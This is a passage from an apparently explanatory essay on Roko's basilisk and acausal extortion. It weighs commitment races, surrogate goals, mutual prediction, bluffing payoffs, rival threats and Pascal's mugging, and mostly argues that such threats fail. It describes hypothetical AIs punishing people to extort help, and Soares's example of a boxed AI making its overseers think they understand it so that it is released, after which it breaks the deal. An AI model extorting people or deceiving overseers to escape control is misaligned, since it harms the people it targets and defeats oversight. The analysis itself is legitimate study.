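Others replied that the AI could apply the same approach to ideas of fairness themselves, by committing to punish people according to how far their idea of fairness differs from its own. Yudkowsky would then have a reason to change his. His method relies on the other agent adapting to him, which a committed agent expects him to do instead. Wei Dai said that he had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's handling of one game into a decision theory. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a structural problem he couldn't solve. He had described properties he thought a solution should have, but couldn't derive one from first principles. His policy therefore still lacks the general proof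 he hoped for in 2010.

Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem. In the discussion of his post, he agreed that properly rational agents would probably handle them well, but he worried that the AIs people actually build might not. He also pointed out that bullying is less worthwhile the more you expect other agents to resist it.

If Roko's AI knows enough about people to think of threatening them, it probably also knows that the basilisk didn't lead most of them to donate. Someone who dismissed the basilisk without thinking about it has, in effect, already committed to refusing. To commit first, the AI would have to set aside what it knows about people's responses, as an updateless agent might, and judge from that less informed position that enough people would give in to make punishing the rest worthwhile.

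Ordinary bargaining theory gives another reason to expect conflict. In *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, Wolitzky (2022) studies a player who claims resources and a responder who sees the claim only imperfectly before accepting or contesting it. Conflict sometimes breaks out even though each knows the other's preferences perfectly, and the risk is greater when the responder sees the claim less clearly. A target of acausal blackmail sees no claim and has to infer it. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that an acausal threatener would have to carry out its threats more often than one who can communicate them directly.

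### Telling a threat from an offer

To ignore threats and accept offers, an agent has to tell them apart. The usual test compares the result of refusing with a baseline, which is what would have happened if the other party hadn't proposed anything. Refusing an offer leaves the agent at the baseline, while refusing a threat leaves it below the baseline if the threatener follows through. Negotiators often threaten to walk away, but this isn't extortion if walking away only puts both sides back where they started.

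People often disagree about the baseline. If a photographer sets out to catch adulterous couples and sells them the pictures, it looks like blackmail. The case is less clear if she caught a couple by accident and charges them to leave out a photograph she would otherwise have published. If a passer-by will pull a drowning child out of a pond only for $1,000, he seems to be extorting money, even though he is only threatening not to help. Most people take rescuing the child as the baseline.

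A milder version of the basilisk could be either a threat or an offer. Suppose the AI gives donors a delightful future and everyone else an ordinary one. This is a threat if the AI would otherwise have given everyone the delightful future, and an offer if it would otherwise have given it to no one. Someone who accepts offers and ignores threats needs to know which it is, but a person alive today may have no way of finding out.

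Roko's own version is more clearly a threat, because being tortured is worse than either baseline. One LessWrong commenter suggested asking what the other party would do if it thought no deal was possible. In the example above, the AI loses 10 units by torturing someone, so it wouldn't torture anybody if it expected nothing in return. That holds even if the AI insists that it would normally torture everyone and that sparing donors is a favour. Roko's version is also a threat by Parfit's distinction, under which "I'll do this unless you do that" is a warning if doing it would be worse only for the other person, and a threat if it would be worse for both.

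The ROSE value also has the baseline problem. It handles the destructive buttons, but a more complicated conditional threat can be hard to distinguish from a conditional bonus. Such threats can still benefit the threatener, though the benefit is proportional to what the threatener would gain from the act, not to how much it would hurt the target. By the time of a later comment, the search had moved on to another solution that provably avoids this difficulty but still needed a lot of work.

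Even if two agents agree on the baseline, they may disagree about how to divide what they can gain beyond it. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each commit to punishing bullies. One thinks it is bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. When they meet years later, they end up locked into all-out war.

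Suppose two AIs, A and B, get nothing unless they make a deal. B can get 100 units as long as A gets no more than 50. Each further unit for A reduces B's maximum by 2, so A can get at most 100, leaving B with nothing. The Nash solution gives A 50 and B 100, which maximizes the product of their shares at 5,000. Since each could get at most 100, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them about 67 each. If A insists on 67 and B insists on 100, they can't make a deal, even though each is asking only for what it considers fair.

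### People who can't bind themselves

An AI might be able to commit to a policy by altering its code, but people can't. Kokotajlo recalls that when he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he couldn't commit to anything. He also mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks readers to imagine how badly this would have gone if she could have committed to the threat.

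This may worry someone who fears the basilisk. If she resolves to ignore the AI, it may predict that her resolve will fail. Dai has pointed out that people aren't very good at resisting threats: many give in to the threat of hell, and governments quite often negotiate with terrorists.

However, people who can't commit to refusing can't commit to obeying either, so they won't necessarily give in. The AI needs its policy to make them more likely to do what it wants. Someone who gives in only sometimes may also do so too rarely to make the threat worthwhile, as with the donor who gives in less than one time in eleven. This is less reassuring if the AI loses very little by punishing people. If it lost 0.1 units instead of 10, the threat would be worthwhile against anyone who gave in more than about one time in 1,000.

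The LessWrong commenter who compared blackmail to the prisoner's dilemma also said Roko would have needed to show either that a norm of reasoning makes it irrational not to give in, or that a human weakness makes people bound to give in. The commenter thought Roko had given no good argument for either.

The decision theories don't supply such a norm. An AI that follows causal decision theory has no reason to punish donors, and neither does one that follows evidential decision theory and has looked up who gave. An AI that follows functional decision theory (FDT) might punish refusal if donors would respond to the threat, but donors who follow FDT have reason to ignore threats from an AI that takes their policy into account. So the threat fails if the AI and the donor follow the same theory, unless the AI has committed to punishing people without considering how they would respond.

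A CDT donor facing an FDT AI could have reason to give in, but only if she were already convinced that the AI would punish her. According to Roko's argument, an AI might have a motive to punish people if they would respond to the threat. The argument doesn't show that they would, so it gives her no independent reason to be convinced. Refusing therefore wouldn't violate any rule of rationality that the argument has established.

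She could still suffer because other people give in. If the AI can't tell people apart and more than one in eleven gives in, it gains on average by threatening everybody. Societies can deal with this sort of problem. Kokotajlo thinks most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, but kidnapping isn't a major problem in most countries because governments suppress it. In his 2010 reply to Roko, Yudkowsky suggested that a friendly AI could do something similar by cancelling out the effects of whatever people did because of real blackmail. The threatener would then gain nothing when people gave in, so it would have no reason to threaten them.

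Dai was less reassured by the comparison with human societies. Human exploiters have to keep their victims alive and stop them from rebelling, which limits what they can take. An acausal threatener could demand that its victims build an AI that serves it and let that AI take over. If they complied, there might be no government or friendly AI left to reverse the takeover.

### Making carried-out threats less harmful

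Some researchers have looked for ways to reduce the damage when a threat fails and the threatener carries it out. Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, suggests giving an agent an extra, meaningless goal in the hope that threats will target it. For example, the agent might want to prevent anyone from making a platinum sphere of a specific diameter. If it cares slightly more about this than about its original goals, a threatener has reason to threaten to make the sphere. The agent gives in as often as it would have otherwise, but if it refuses, the threatener only makes a sphere. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Oesterheld in 2016 and notes that Yudkowsky independently considered something similar.

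In the earlier example of independent commitments, the target lost an average of 275 units, 250 from punishment and 25 from giving in. With a surrogate goal that worked perfectly, the target would lose only 25 units, as measured by its original goals. The threatener would still gain 22.5, so it would have no reason to object.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives a more general version, in which people let representatives play a game for them. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the representatives' instructions that makes everyone better off, however the representatives would have played under their original instructions. For example, agents could agree that if bargaining fails, they will honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. A and B could do this even if they still disagree about whether B's fair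 share is 67 or 100.

Agents also need a reason to take part. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni et al., 2024) studies programs that can read each other's source code and gives conditions under which each would choose such an improvement. In an April 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk explains that these results assume the agents commit independently, which suits agents who never interact. But each agent must also be able to verify how the other's program would have responded to different commitments. Otherwise, it may worry that the other will bargain harder because a failed negotiation has become less harmful. An acausal bargainer without its partner's code can't check this directly.

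A surrogate goal also has to be more attractive to threaten than the real one. Baumann notes in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the threatener and the target usually won't know exactly how the two compare. A threatener that doesn't know about the surrogate goal has no reason to target it. The Center adds that surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. An AI that expects threats from distant agents might be able to do this, but Roko's donors can't, because people can't make themselves dread a platinum sphere more than torture.

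## Whether a human and a future AI could predict each other well enough

A donor faces a threat only if the AI's policy can influence what she does, and for that each has to predict the other. The AI has to know how she would have responded to a policy of punishing refusal. Her response also has to depend on whether the AI would really punish her, not just on whether she believes it would. Alice and Bob meet both conditions because each knows the other's source code. A donor in 2010 and an AI in 2040 know much less about each other. The donor is in the worse position because she can't study an AI that doesn't exist yet, while the AI can study what she left behind.

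### What an AI could learn from records

Retellings tend to assume that the AI could predict humans well enough. West Coast Stat Views quotes one in which Carl Brown of Internet of Bugs describes predicting what humanity will do as only the beginning of such an AI's powers.

If the donor is alive, the AI could question her or perhaps scan her brain. If she is dead, it has her bank statements, emails and posts, plus whatever it knows about people in general. That may be enough to establish what she gave and what she had read. It is harder to work out what she would have given if the AI's policy had been different, because she lived through only one of the two cases. Suppose she read Roko's post and gave $500 a week later. She may have given because she was frightened or because a friend asked her for money.

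The AI could measure the effect of hearing the argument by looking at thousands of donors and comparing people who had heard it with people who hadn't. This comparison can't measure the effect of the AI's policy, because everyone in it lived before the same AI, with the same policy. To know what people would have done if the policy had been different, the AI has to work out how well they could distinguish an AI that would punish them from one that wouldn't.

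In a 2026 exchange on LessWrong, a user who feared the basilisk suggested that the AI's simulations of people needn't be exact, as long as the people in them can't tell that they are in a simulation. That might be enough to make someone doubt whether she is the original. But a simulated person with no idea where she is may still choose differently from the dead woman she resembles, and the AI needs to predict the dead woman's choice. (For a person in a distant part of the universe, it has no records at all, only general knowledge of how such people tend to choose.)

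### Why a bluff is better than a punishment

In the earlier example, the threatener gains 100 units when a target complies and loses 10 when it punishes one. A policy of punishing refusal raises compliance from 10% to 30% and gains the AI 13 units on average. If the targets believe the AI will punish them but it never does, it still gains 20 units from the extra compliance and avoids losing 7 on punishments. The AI therefore does best if people believe its threat and it never carries it out.

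Donald's correct prediction of Stormy was the only thing that stopped her from bluffing him without a letter. If a target predicts the threatener poorly, the threatener can bluff without sending any message. The AI in the basilisk story could bluff this way without doing anything, because people frighten each other with the story.

Let f be the probability that a target complies if the AI is bluffing, and let a, as before, be the probability if the threat is real. Carrying out the threat is better for the AI than bluffing only if

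(a − f)G > (1 − a)k.

With a at 30%, the right-hand side is 7, so f, the rate of compliance if the AI were bluffing, must be more than 7 percentage points lower, or below 23%. A person who can't distinguish a real threat from a bluff complies equally often in both cases, so a equals f and the AI wastes 7 units by punishing.

A target doesn't have to be very good at telling real threats from bluffs, though. Suppose she complies half the time when she judges a threat to be real, and a tenth of the time when she judges it to be a bluff. Suppose also that she is as likely to recognize a real threat as she is to recognize a bluff.

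| Chance that she judges correctly | Complies if the threat is real | Complies if it is a bluff | AI's gain from punishing | AI's gain from bluffing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 30% | 13 | 20 |
| 60% | 34% | 26% | 17.4 | 16 |
| 70% | 38% | 22% | 21.8 | 12 |
| 90% | 46% | 14% | 30.6 | 4 |

If she judges correctly 50% of the time, she is only guessing, and the AI prefers to bluff. Punishing becomes the better policy for the AI once her accuracy is a little over 58%.

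### Knowing enough to be a target

When Yudkowsky explained on Reddit in 2014 why he thought the basilisk failed, he gave the donor's lack of knowledge as a further obstacle. Under timeless decision theory, two players trying to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma each need very strong knowledge of how the other reasons. Each would ideally like to defect while the other cooperates in the belief that both will, and without that knowledge neither can be confident that the other won't do this.

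Punishing refusal is the blackmailer's version of cooperating, so the donor would need the same kind of knowledge about the AI. Yudkowsky thought "there is literally nobody on Earth, including me" who knew enough to be open to this kind of blackmail, even if they tried to be.

He also asked why anyone would try to predict the other party. Two AIs that wanted to cooperate might go to great lengths to understand each other, but the target of a threat has no such reason, because success would only give the AI a motive to carry out the threat.

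In *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, Raemon (2023) repeats Yudkowsky's explanation for readers who are frightened by the idea. LessWrong's moderators get a new user with this fear about once a month, according to the post. Raemon thinks that vaguely imagining a future AI doesn't count as simulating it, and would want a brain at least the size of a planet before trying to make a specific, conditional deal with one. Raemon also points out that if thinking about such threats were dangerous, thinking about them more would be a bad way to become safe.

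The objection came up again in the 2026 exchange, in one reply to the worried user, who had asked for a single clear reason why acausal extortion doesn't work. The reply was that the AI could carry out the punishment in the user's mental model of the AI but not in reality, because it would know that the user couldn't tell the difference. To be at risk, a person would have to do something like mathematics about particular AI designs, in enough detail to work out how much the AI could tell about the person's ability to predict it. Someone who had only philosophized about the basilisk would not have done anything close to this, and the AI would know that.

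If this is right, the AI's skill at understanding people weakens the threat. The more it can learn from a donor's emails and notes, the more certain it can be that she never found out which kind of AI it would be.

Being frightened of a future AI takes much less knowledge than predicting it. If a donor would lose 100 units by giving in and 1,000 by being punished, she has reason to give in whenever the chance of punishment is above 10%. But her fear alone only gives the AI more reason to bluff. Once she notices that the AI would rather bluff than punish her, she has less reason to be afraid, and the bluff works less well.

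### An agent that takes both boxes

Soares explains the same requirement from the AI's side in a post about people who expect followers of logical decision theories to be friendly to each other. Some of them hope that an AI that wants only paperclips would still leave humanity a few galaxies. Soares replies that such an AI cooperates only when doing so gets it more paperclips.

He imagines that someone called Omicron puts $1,000,000 in one box and $1,000 in another, then offers both to an agent that follows one of these theories. The agent takes both boxes, because Omicron would have filled them whatever it chose. It would take only one in Newcomb's problem, where the contents depend on its choice. It also defects in a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, because its choice doesn't affect what the rock does.

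A donor whose fear doesn't depend on what the AI would really do is like the rock. The AI benefits from whatever she gives whether or not it punishes anyone, so it has no reason to punish.

Much of Soares's post concerns a trade in which the human has a better chance of predicting the AI than Roko's donor does. In his example, you have locked a paperclip-maximizing AI in a box, and you offer to release it if it will later give you half the universe. You read its code, don't fully understand it, and decide there is a 50% chance that it will keep its side of the deal. Your expected share is a quarter of the universe, which is more than you expect from the next AI, so you let it out.

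Soares argues that you will get nothing, because you can't tell an AI that would keep the deal from the many that would cheat you, and you would have released any of them. An AI that cheats you is just as free and gets twice as many paperclips. If the AI couldn't escape otherwise, it would have a reason to make itself easy to understand, so that you could see it would keep the deal. But it would have a stronger reason to make you think you understood it when you didn't. Soares suspects that anyone who could detect this deception would know enough about minds to build a benevolent AI instead, and wouldn't need the deal.

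The same argument applies if the AI's half of the bargain is a punishment. A donor has one advantage over you, because an AI that doesn't exist yet can't set out to deceive her. However, she knows only that there may be an AI one day, while you have the AI's code in front of you.

Punishment might take so little of a superintelligence's resources that even a minute chance of influencing her would justify it, but this argument fails if the AI can be certain enough that it won't influence her. Soares considers a similar argument about trade. A single star system is only about one part in 10²⁴ of what an AI could reach, so to justify keeping it, the AI would have to put the chance that your decision depends on its own below about one in 10²⁴, roughly the chance of 80 fair coins all landing heads. Soares guesses that a superintelligence could still be that certain, because it could study you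 and watch you fail to look in the right place. If he is right, the difference between a and f could be smaller than one part in 10²⁴, and the AI would then have no reason to punish people even if k were only that fraction of G.

He also describes an exception, in which a tenth of an agent's opponents are rocks and the others cooperate only with agents that would cooperate with a rock. With the earlier payoffs (10 points each if both cooperate, 15 for a lone defector and 1 each if both defect), an agent that cooperates with everyone gets 10 points on average. An agent that defects against rocks gets 15 points from a rock and 1 from anyone else, or 2.4 on average, so an agent should cooperate with the rocks too.

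An AI might likewise punish people who couldn't tell a threat from a bluff, if it also expected to deal with agents that could and that would obey only an AI that punished everyone. Soares doubts that the more powerful agents an AI might meet are like this, at least for trades. Nobody has observed any of them, so this too is a guess.

### Whether a rough model would do

The user in the 2026 exchange wasn't convinced that blackmail requires a detailed model. In *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, Horosphere objects more broadly that the usual arguments that people are immune are inconclusive.

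The user compared the AI to a chess engine. People can't predict a strong engine's exact moves, but anyone who knows the rules can predict that it will usually give up a pawn before a queen. Perhaps people can similarly predict, without knowing how an AI works, that it will want to exist. The user also thought that the basilisk might be Newcomb's problem with the roles reversed, with the human as the predictor and the AI as the player. With the standard prizes, taking one box is worthwhile even if the predictor is right only slightly more than half the time. A commenter on Raemon's post raised a similar point, asking why punishing people wouldn't be worthwhile if it made them even slightly more likely to comply.

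They are right that the model needn't be precise. In the table above, judging correctly 60% of the time was enough. If the AI lost 0.1 units by punishing someone, rather than 10, any accuracy above about 50.1% would be enough.

But the donor has to distinguish an AI that would punish from one that would bluff. Both would want to exist and would want people to help, so from those goals the donor can infer the purpose of a threat, but not whether the AI would carry it out. The equivalent in chess would be predicting a sacrifice that benefits the engine only if its opponent foresees it.

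The comparison with Newcomb's problem has the same difficulty, because a predictor can be right fairly often without responding to your choice at all. Suppose that 60% of people take one box, and a predictor assumes that everybody will. He is right 60% of the time, but he fills the box whatever you are going to do, so you should take both. A donor who reasons that powerful beings generally carry out their threats is predicting in the same way. She might be right about the AI, but her prediction would have been the same if it had been bluffing.

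Having many donors to threaten doesn't help the AI. Defenders of Oesterheld's kind of cooperation note that a tiny influence on each of a huge number of agents can add up to a large one. If each of a million balls independently has a one in a thousand chance of being blue, hundreds of them are almost certainly blue. With threats, however, the AI's losses from carrying out the punishments add up too. In the original example, the AI needs a difference of more than 7 points per person, whether it threatens ten people or ten million.

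A rough model works best if the answer follows from a short argument. A child who can divide 507 by 13 can work out what answer a superintelligence would get without simulating it. Critch argues in *Acausal normalcy* that distant agents would do better to write out arguments or proofs about each other than to run simulations, because arguments take much less computation. So if there were a short, valid argument that any rational AI would punish Roko's donors, a donor who found it would know that the threat was real.

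Roko didn't give a reason to think a human and a future AI could predict each other well enough, and one would be difficult to find. The AI has a reason to punish only if donors' choices depend on whether it would punish, so the argument needs a premise about the donors as well as one about the AI. Two programs could get around this with the kind of proof that makes FairBots cooperate. One would commit to the threat if it found a proof that the other would give in, and the other would give in if it found a proof that the threat was real. But the proof depends on how both programs work, so no valid proof exists if a donor wouldn't give in even after finding one.

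### Whether similar reasoning would do

Cooperation through similar reasoning doesn't require simulations or proofs. The worried user recalled Yudkowsky suggesting that it could be rational to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with a paperclip maximizer from another universe. The user asked why something so remote couldn't also blackmail you, if you can trade with it without knowing it in detail.

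One difference between trade and blackmail is that trading partners both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so if each expects the other to reach the same conclusion, both cooperate. In blackmail, one agent decides whether to make a threat and the other decides whether to give in, and they want different outcomes.

Suppose that the AI and the donor are so alike that the AI punishes refusal if and only if the donor gives in to threats. The AI would then gain 100 units by choosing to punish refusal and nothing otherwise, so it would choose to punish refusal. The donor would lose 100 units by giving in and nothing by refusing, so she would refuse. This contradicts the assumption that their choices match. A donor who takes the similarity seriously therefore has no special reason to give in. If anything, her refusal would be evidence that the AI doesn't make such threats.

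It is also doubtful that a human and a future AI would reason alike about this. Someone in the 2026 exchange suggested thinking of a superintelligence as having the equivalent of millions of years of history, including several conceptual revolutions. The user replied that a human and an AI might still share certain thoughts, and that most people who had considered the basilisk might count as equivalent for the AI's purposes.

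A human and a superintelligence would probably agree about long division, and perhaps about much of logic. But human experts disagree about whether it is rational to carry out a threat that can no longer change anything. If one person's opinion on this is poor evidence of another's, it is unlikely to be good evidence of a superintelligence's.

A commenter on Raemon's post adds that understanding a decision theory isn't the same as implementing it. Someone can explain FDT well and still decide how much to donate based on fear, habit and what her friends give. An AI that follows FDT would share her understanding of the theory but make its choice by a different procedure.

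The records that help the AI predict people also weaken the link between its choice and theirs. Once it has looked up who donated, it can learn almost nothing more about what they did from its own choice, unless it decides updatelessly, choosing its policy as if it had not yet seen the records.

### After the AI exists

These objections apply to people who have to guess what a future AI would do. Another commenter on Raemon's post agreed that acausal extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work, but was "pretty worried" about what happens after advanced AI arrives. People might then have AIs to work out what a distant threatener would do, and two AIs might be able to predict each other as well as Alice and Bob could.

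Yudkowsky's objection depends on what people knew in 2014, and they could learn more. The commenter thought that fully understanding the issue would require solving philosophical problems that people probably won't solve soon without a superintelligence's help. The commenter therefore wanted AIs whose philosophical ability keeps pace with their other abilities, so that the AIs could correct users' mistakes instead of just deferring to users.

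## Rival threats, tiny probabilities and norms among many agents

So far, the future AI has been the only agent that might punish anyone. But a donor who can imagine an AI that punishes people for refusing to help it can also imagine one that punishes them for helping.

Let p₁ be the probability that someone will punish you if you don't comply with a threat, and p₂ the probability that someone will punish you if you do. Suppose that either punishment does harm h, and that complying costs c. You expect to lose p₁h if you refuse and c + p₂h if you comply, so complying pays only if

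(p₁ − p₂)h > c.

Suppose c is 100, h is 1,000,000 and p₁ is 0.2%. With no rival threat, you expect to lose 2,000 units by refusing and 100 by complying, so you should comply. If p₂ is 0.195%, complying reduces your expected punishment by only 50 units and still loses you 100, so you should refuse. A rival threat that is nearly as likely as the original is therefore enough to make refusing the better choice.

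In the 2026 LessWrong exchange with the user who feared the basilisk, someone imagined two possible AIs that hate each other, each of which would torture anyone who had helped to create the other. Another comment on the site describes Tom, an AI on Earth, and Egbert, a superintelligence in another universe. Egbert has made a trillion copies of Tom, and if Tom concludes that it is probably one of them, Egbert seems to have power over it. But Tom can't observe Egbert, and its only reason to believe in Egbert is some theory that all possible worlds exist. That theory also implies that there is an Egbert-2 with a trillion copies of Tom and different demands.

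The demands need not cancel, so the commenter went too far in concluding that dealings between universes are never rational. Oesterheld's traders have some evidence, from biological and cultural evolution, about which values are common, whereas Tom has no such evidence about what Egbert wants.

Rival threats also give the AI less reason to make its own. If donors can't tell which of several threateners to obey, a policy of punishing refusal does little to change what they do.

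### Many gods

The mathematician Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that you should try to believe in God even if you think God probably doesn't exist. By believing, you lose something finite at most, and you could gain an infinite reward. Denis Diderot replied that an imam could reason the same way. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager about God* explains, worshipping one god may bring infinite punishment if a different one exists.

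Philosophers have also described gods who prefer unbelievers. The "Professor's God" rewards people who remain sceptical for lack of evidence and punishes those who believe out of self-interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mention Michael Martin's "perverse master", who might punish people who wager for him. An AI that punishes people for giving in to basilisks would resemble these gods.

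Some critics think that any nonzero probability of such a god defeats the wager, since not believing then has infinite expected value too. Duncan disagrees in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*. Imagine an urn with 999,999 black marbles and one white one, and two lottery tickets whose prize is infinite happiness. One ticket wins if you draw a black marble, and the other wins if you draw the white one. Both have infinite expected value, but it would be absurd not to care which you got.

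Duncan therefore replaces the infinite reward with a finite reward, H, that can be as large as one likes. Christian belief is then better than unbelief if the probability of a god who saves only Christians exceeds the probability of a god who saves only sceptics by more than f/H. Here f is a finite amount that reflects what a person gives up in this life by making each choice. This is the formula above, with a reward in place of a punishment. As H grows, f/H approaches zero, so the choice depends only on which god is more probable.

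Duncan argues that nobody can tell whether a god who saves Christians is more likely to exist than one who saves sceptics. Scripture provides weak evidence for the god who saves Christians. But if a god left people without enough evidence to believe, rewarding those who withheld belief would be less unjust than rewarding those who believed anyway, which makes the god who saves sceptics a little more plausible. Duncan thinks both probabilities are so low that they differ by at most a tiny fraction of a percentage point, which is too small for people to estimate.

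A donor who thinks the AI's punishment could be arbitrarily bad is in a similar position. If she has no idea which of the opposing threats is more likely, the formula doesn't imply that she should comply, even if she can't show that the threats are equally likely.

### Whether the threats cancel

The worried user thought one could tell which threat was likelier. Almost any AI would want to exist, whatever its other goals, so an AI that punishes people for not helping to create it is a more natural guess than one that punishes people for helping. Pascal's God can easily be replaced with a god who punishes believers, but a reversed basilisk is much less plausible than the original. The user also thought Roko's version was a Schelling point, an option that people settle on without communicating because it stands out. It stands out because far more people have thought about it than about its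 rivals.

This is partly right, since an AI that wanted never to have existed would be strange, and a threat can influence only people who have imagined it. But a rival doesn't have to be the basilisk's exact opposite. If two AIs each want to exist and only one can, helping either of them harms the other, so the same natural motive produces both threats.

Suppose that people will build one of ten AIs, each equally likely, and that your help would hardly change these odds. Whichever AI they build has a 1% chance of punishing everyone who didn't help it in particular, and a 0.2% chance of punishing only those who helped a rival. If you help nobody, your risk of punishment is 1%. If you help one of the ten, there is a 90% chance that people build a different one, which might punish you for either reason. Your risk is then 0.9 × 1.2%, or 1.08%, so helping makes you slightly less safe.

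The user replied that the AIs might cooperate. As a group, they would benefit if people helped to create any of them, so all ten might agree to spare anyone who had helped one of them. However, some of the AIs might want opposite things, and some might care about human welfare. The user's opponent thought that AIs with roughly human values could well be the largest single group, because designers would be aiming for those values and failures would be scattered across many others. The user expected such AIs to be a small minority. Neither had evidence beyond intuitions about how AI development will go.

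The threat's fame doesn't make the AI that would carry it out any more likely to exist, because which AI people build depends almost entirely on technical and political events that nobody can foresee in detail. It is also unclear what a donor should do to make one AI more likely than another. The user suggested that a slightly different AI might regard itself as the same being, and so wouldn't count as a rival. But if a donor's help can only make the AI slightly different, the AI has little reason to threaten her.

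These answers make p₁ − p₂ smaller and harder to estimate, but they don't show it is zero. The user accepted most of the uncertainty and still thought the probabilities, perhaps below 1%, favoured obeying. If h has no upper limit, even a tiny difference would be enough.

### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky (2007) isolated this problem in *Pascal's Mugging*, three years before Roko's post. A stranger asks you for five dollars and says that if you refuse, he will use magic powers from outside the Matrix to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows (^) are a notation for enormous numbers. Two arrows give 3^^3, which is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. Three give 3^^^3, a tower of 3s, each the exponent of the one below, about 7.6 trillion levels high. The mugger's number has four arrows and is far larger.

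The stranger is almost certainly lying. But suppose you assign probabilities by a formal version of Occam's razor, in which each extra bit in the shortest program that describes a hypothesis halves its probability. A short program can compute the stranger's number, so the threat can become vastly worse while becoming only slightly less probable, and the expected number of deaths is still astronomical.

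Yudkowsky thought the many-gods objection easily dealt with Pascal's original wager, because infinite rewards are all the same size and one can argue that they cancel. With finite stakes, one has to compare the probabilities. The stranger might kill the people if you do pay, but unless that is exactly as likely as killing them if you don't, the tiny difference multiplied by 3^^^^3 outweighs everything else in the calculation. Yudkowsky found paying absurd but had no satisfactory solution, and he worried that an AI strictly following such a calculation would not share his sense that something had gone wrong.

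Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) replaced the threat with a promise. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers Pascal a deal. Pascal's wallet holds 10 livres, worth one happy day to him. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep any promise he makes at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return for the wallet. Pascal hands it over because the offer's expected value is 100 happy days and the wallet is worth only one.

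Whatever probability p you give the mugger, he can name a reward larger than c/p. His argument works only if you state p first, or if p falls more slowly than the reward rises. Earlier in the dialogue, Pascal gives the mugger a one in 1,000 chance of bringing him 100 livres but a much lower chance of bringing him 20,000. Pascal goes wrong later, when he agrees to a single probability that covers any promise.

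The LessWrong post *Pascal’s Mugging as an epistemic problem* points out that a policy of ignoring threats works against Yudkowsky's mugger but not Bostrom's, because Bostrom's mugger offers a trade. The policy would also fail against the milder basilisk, which only rewards donors, if its reward counts as an offer.

### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to put a limit on how good or bad outcomes can be. If nothing could be worse for you than losing 1,000,000 units, then giving up 100 units makes sense only if it lowers the probability of that loss by more than 1 in 10,000, however much torture a mugger threatens. But outcomes near the limit then become almost equally bad, so a trillion years of torture might be hardly any worse than a billion. The limit is also hard to choose. One LessWrong commenter complained that a limit equivalent to 20 happy years would let muggers take nearly everything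 you have, whereas with a lower one you probably wouldn't bother to save for retirement.

Another response is to treat every probability below some threshold as zero. But one can divide any large risk into tiny ones. In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan (2023) have the mugger point out that he might be about to knock Pascal out. The chance that he does so in any particular quadrillionth of a second is tiny, yet Pascal would be foolish to ignore all those chances and stand still. Hiller and Hasan also think a driver shouldn't ignore the slight chance that the emissions from one journey will make the world worse.

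A third remedy is to make the probability fall as the stakes rise. In Hiller and Hasan's dialogue, Pascal says that the chance of receiving x days of bliss is one in 1,000,000 × (x + 1,000). The expected reward is then less than a millionth of a day, however large x is. The mugger answers that 2ˣ of his colleagues are silently promising Pascal x days each, so the expected total again grows without limit as x rises. Pascal can make his probabilities fall even faster, but the mugger objects that Pascal's only reason for doing so would be to keep his wallet.

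The economist Robin Hanson suggested a better reason. Few people can decide the fate of a vast number of others, so the more people you could supposedly save, the less likely you are to have that power. If the probability falls in proportion to the number of people, the lower probability cancels out the larger number. Yudkowsky replied that you would then have to reject a theory that gave you such influence even if you had overwhelming observational evidence for it. Hanson's argument also does little for Roko's donor, who fears that one person will suffer for a very long time, not that many people will suffer.

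Yudkowsky had considered penalizing hypotheses that require a lot of computation. That would rule out the 3^^^^3 simulated victims, but it would also favour the hypothesis that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, since a universe with real galaxies takes far more computation.

Hiller and Hasan prefer a "many muggers" reply, based on the many-gods objection. Somebody else in the alley might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss because he refused the mugger. Pascal hadn't thought of this, but he has no reason to think it less likely than the mugger keeping his promise. They let him ignore a remote possibility only when a matching one offsets it. So he must still consider the risk that the mugger will knock him out, which he can reduce by walking away.

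They also argue that the mugger's offer is evidence against his story, because someone with unlimited powers would hardly need Pascal's wallet. But their solution works only if the remote possibilities on each side balance. In the dialogue, the stranger who defends Pascal concedes that if they didn't, Pascal might have to accept the offer. Yudkowsky denied that they would balance exactly, and it isn't clear why they should.

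### Whether the basilisk is a mugging

The basilisk resembles a mugging if it relies on a terrible punishment to make up for a tiny probability. People also learn of both in a similar way, because somebody draws their attention to one remote possibility and not to its rivals. In the basilisk's case that was Roko, and no AI had given any sign of wanting to punish anyone. (A mugger at least makes the threat himself, which might count slightly in its favour.)

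The worried user denied the resemblance, arguing that the probabilities differ by orders of magnitude. Hardly anyone expects to meet a wizard from outside the Matrix, but many people expect a superintelligent AI. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Pascal's mugging* supports part of this reply. It notes that a mugging requires both very small probabilities and very high stakes, and that people sometimes wrongly apply the term to anything with high stakes. Roko's own figures, 1% and 1 in 500, would make the basilisk an ordinary risk that a careful person should take seriously.

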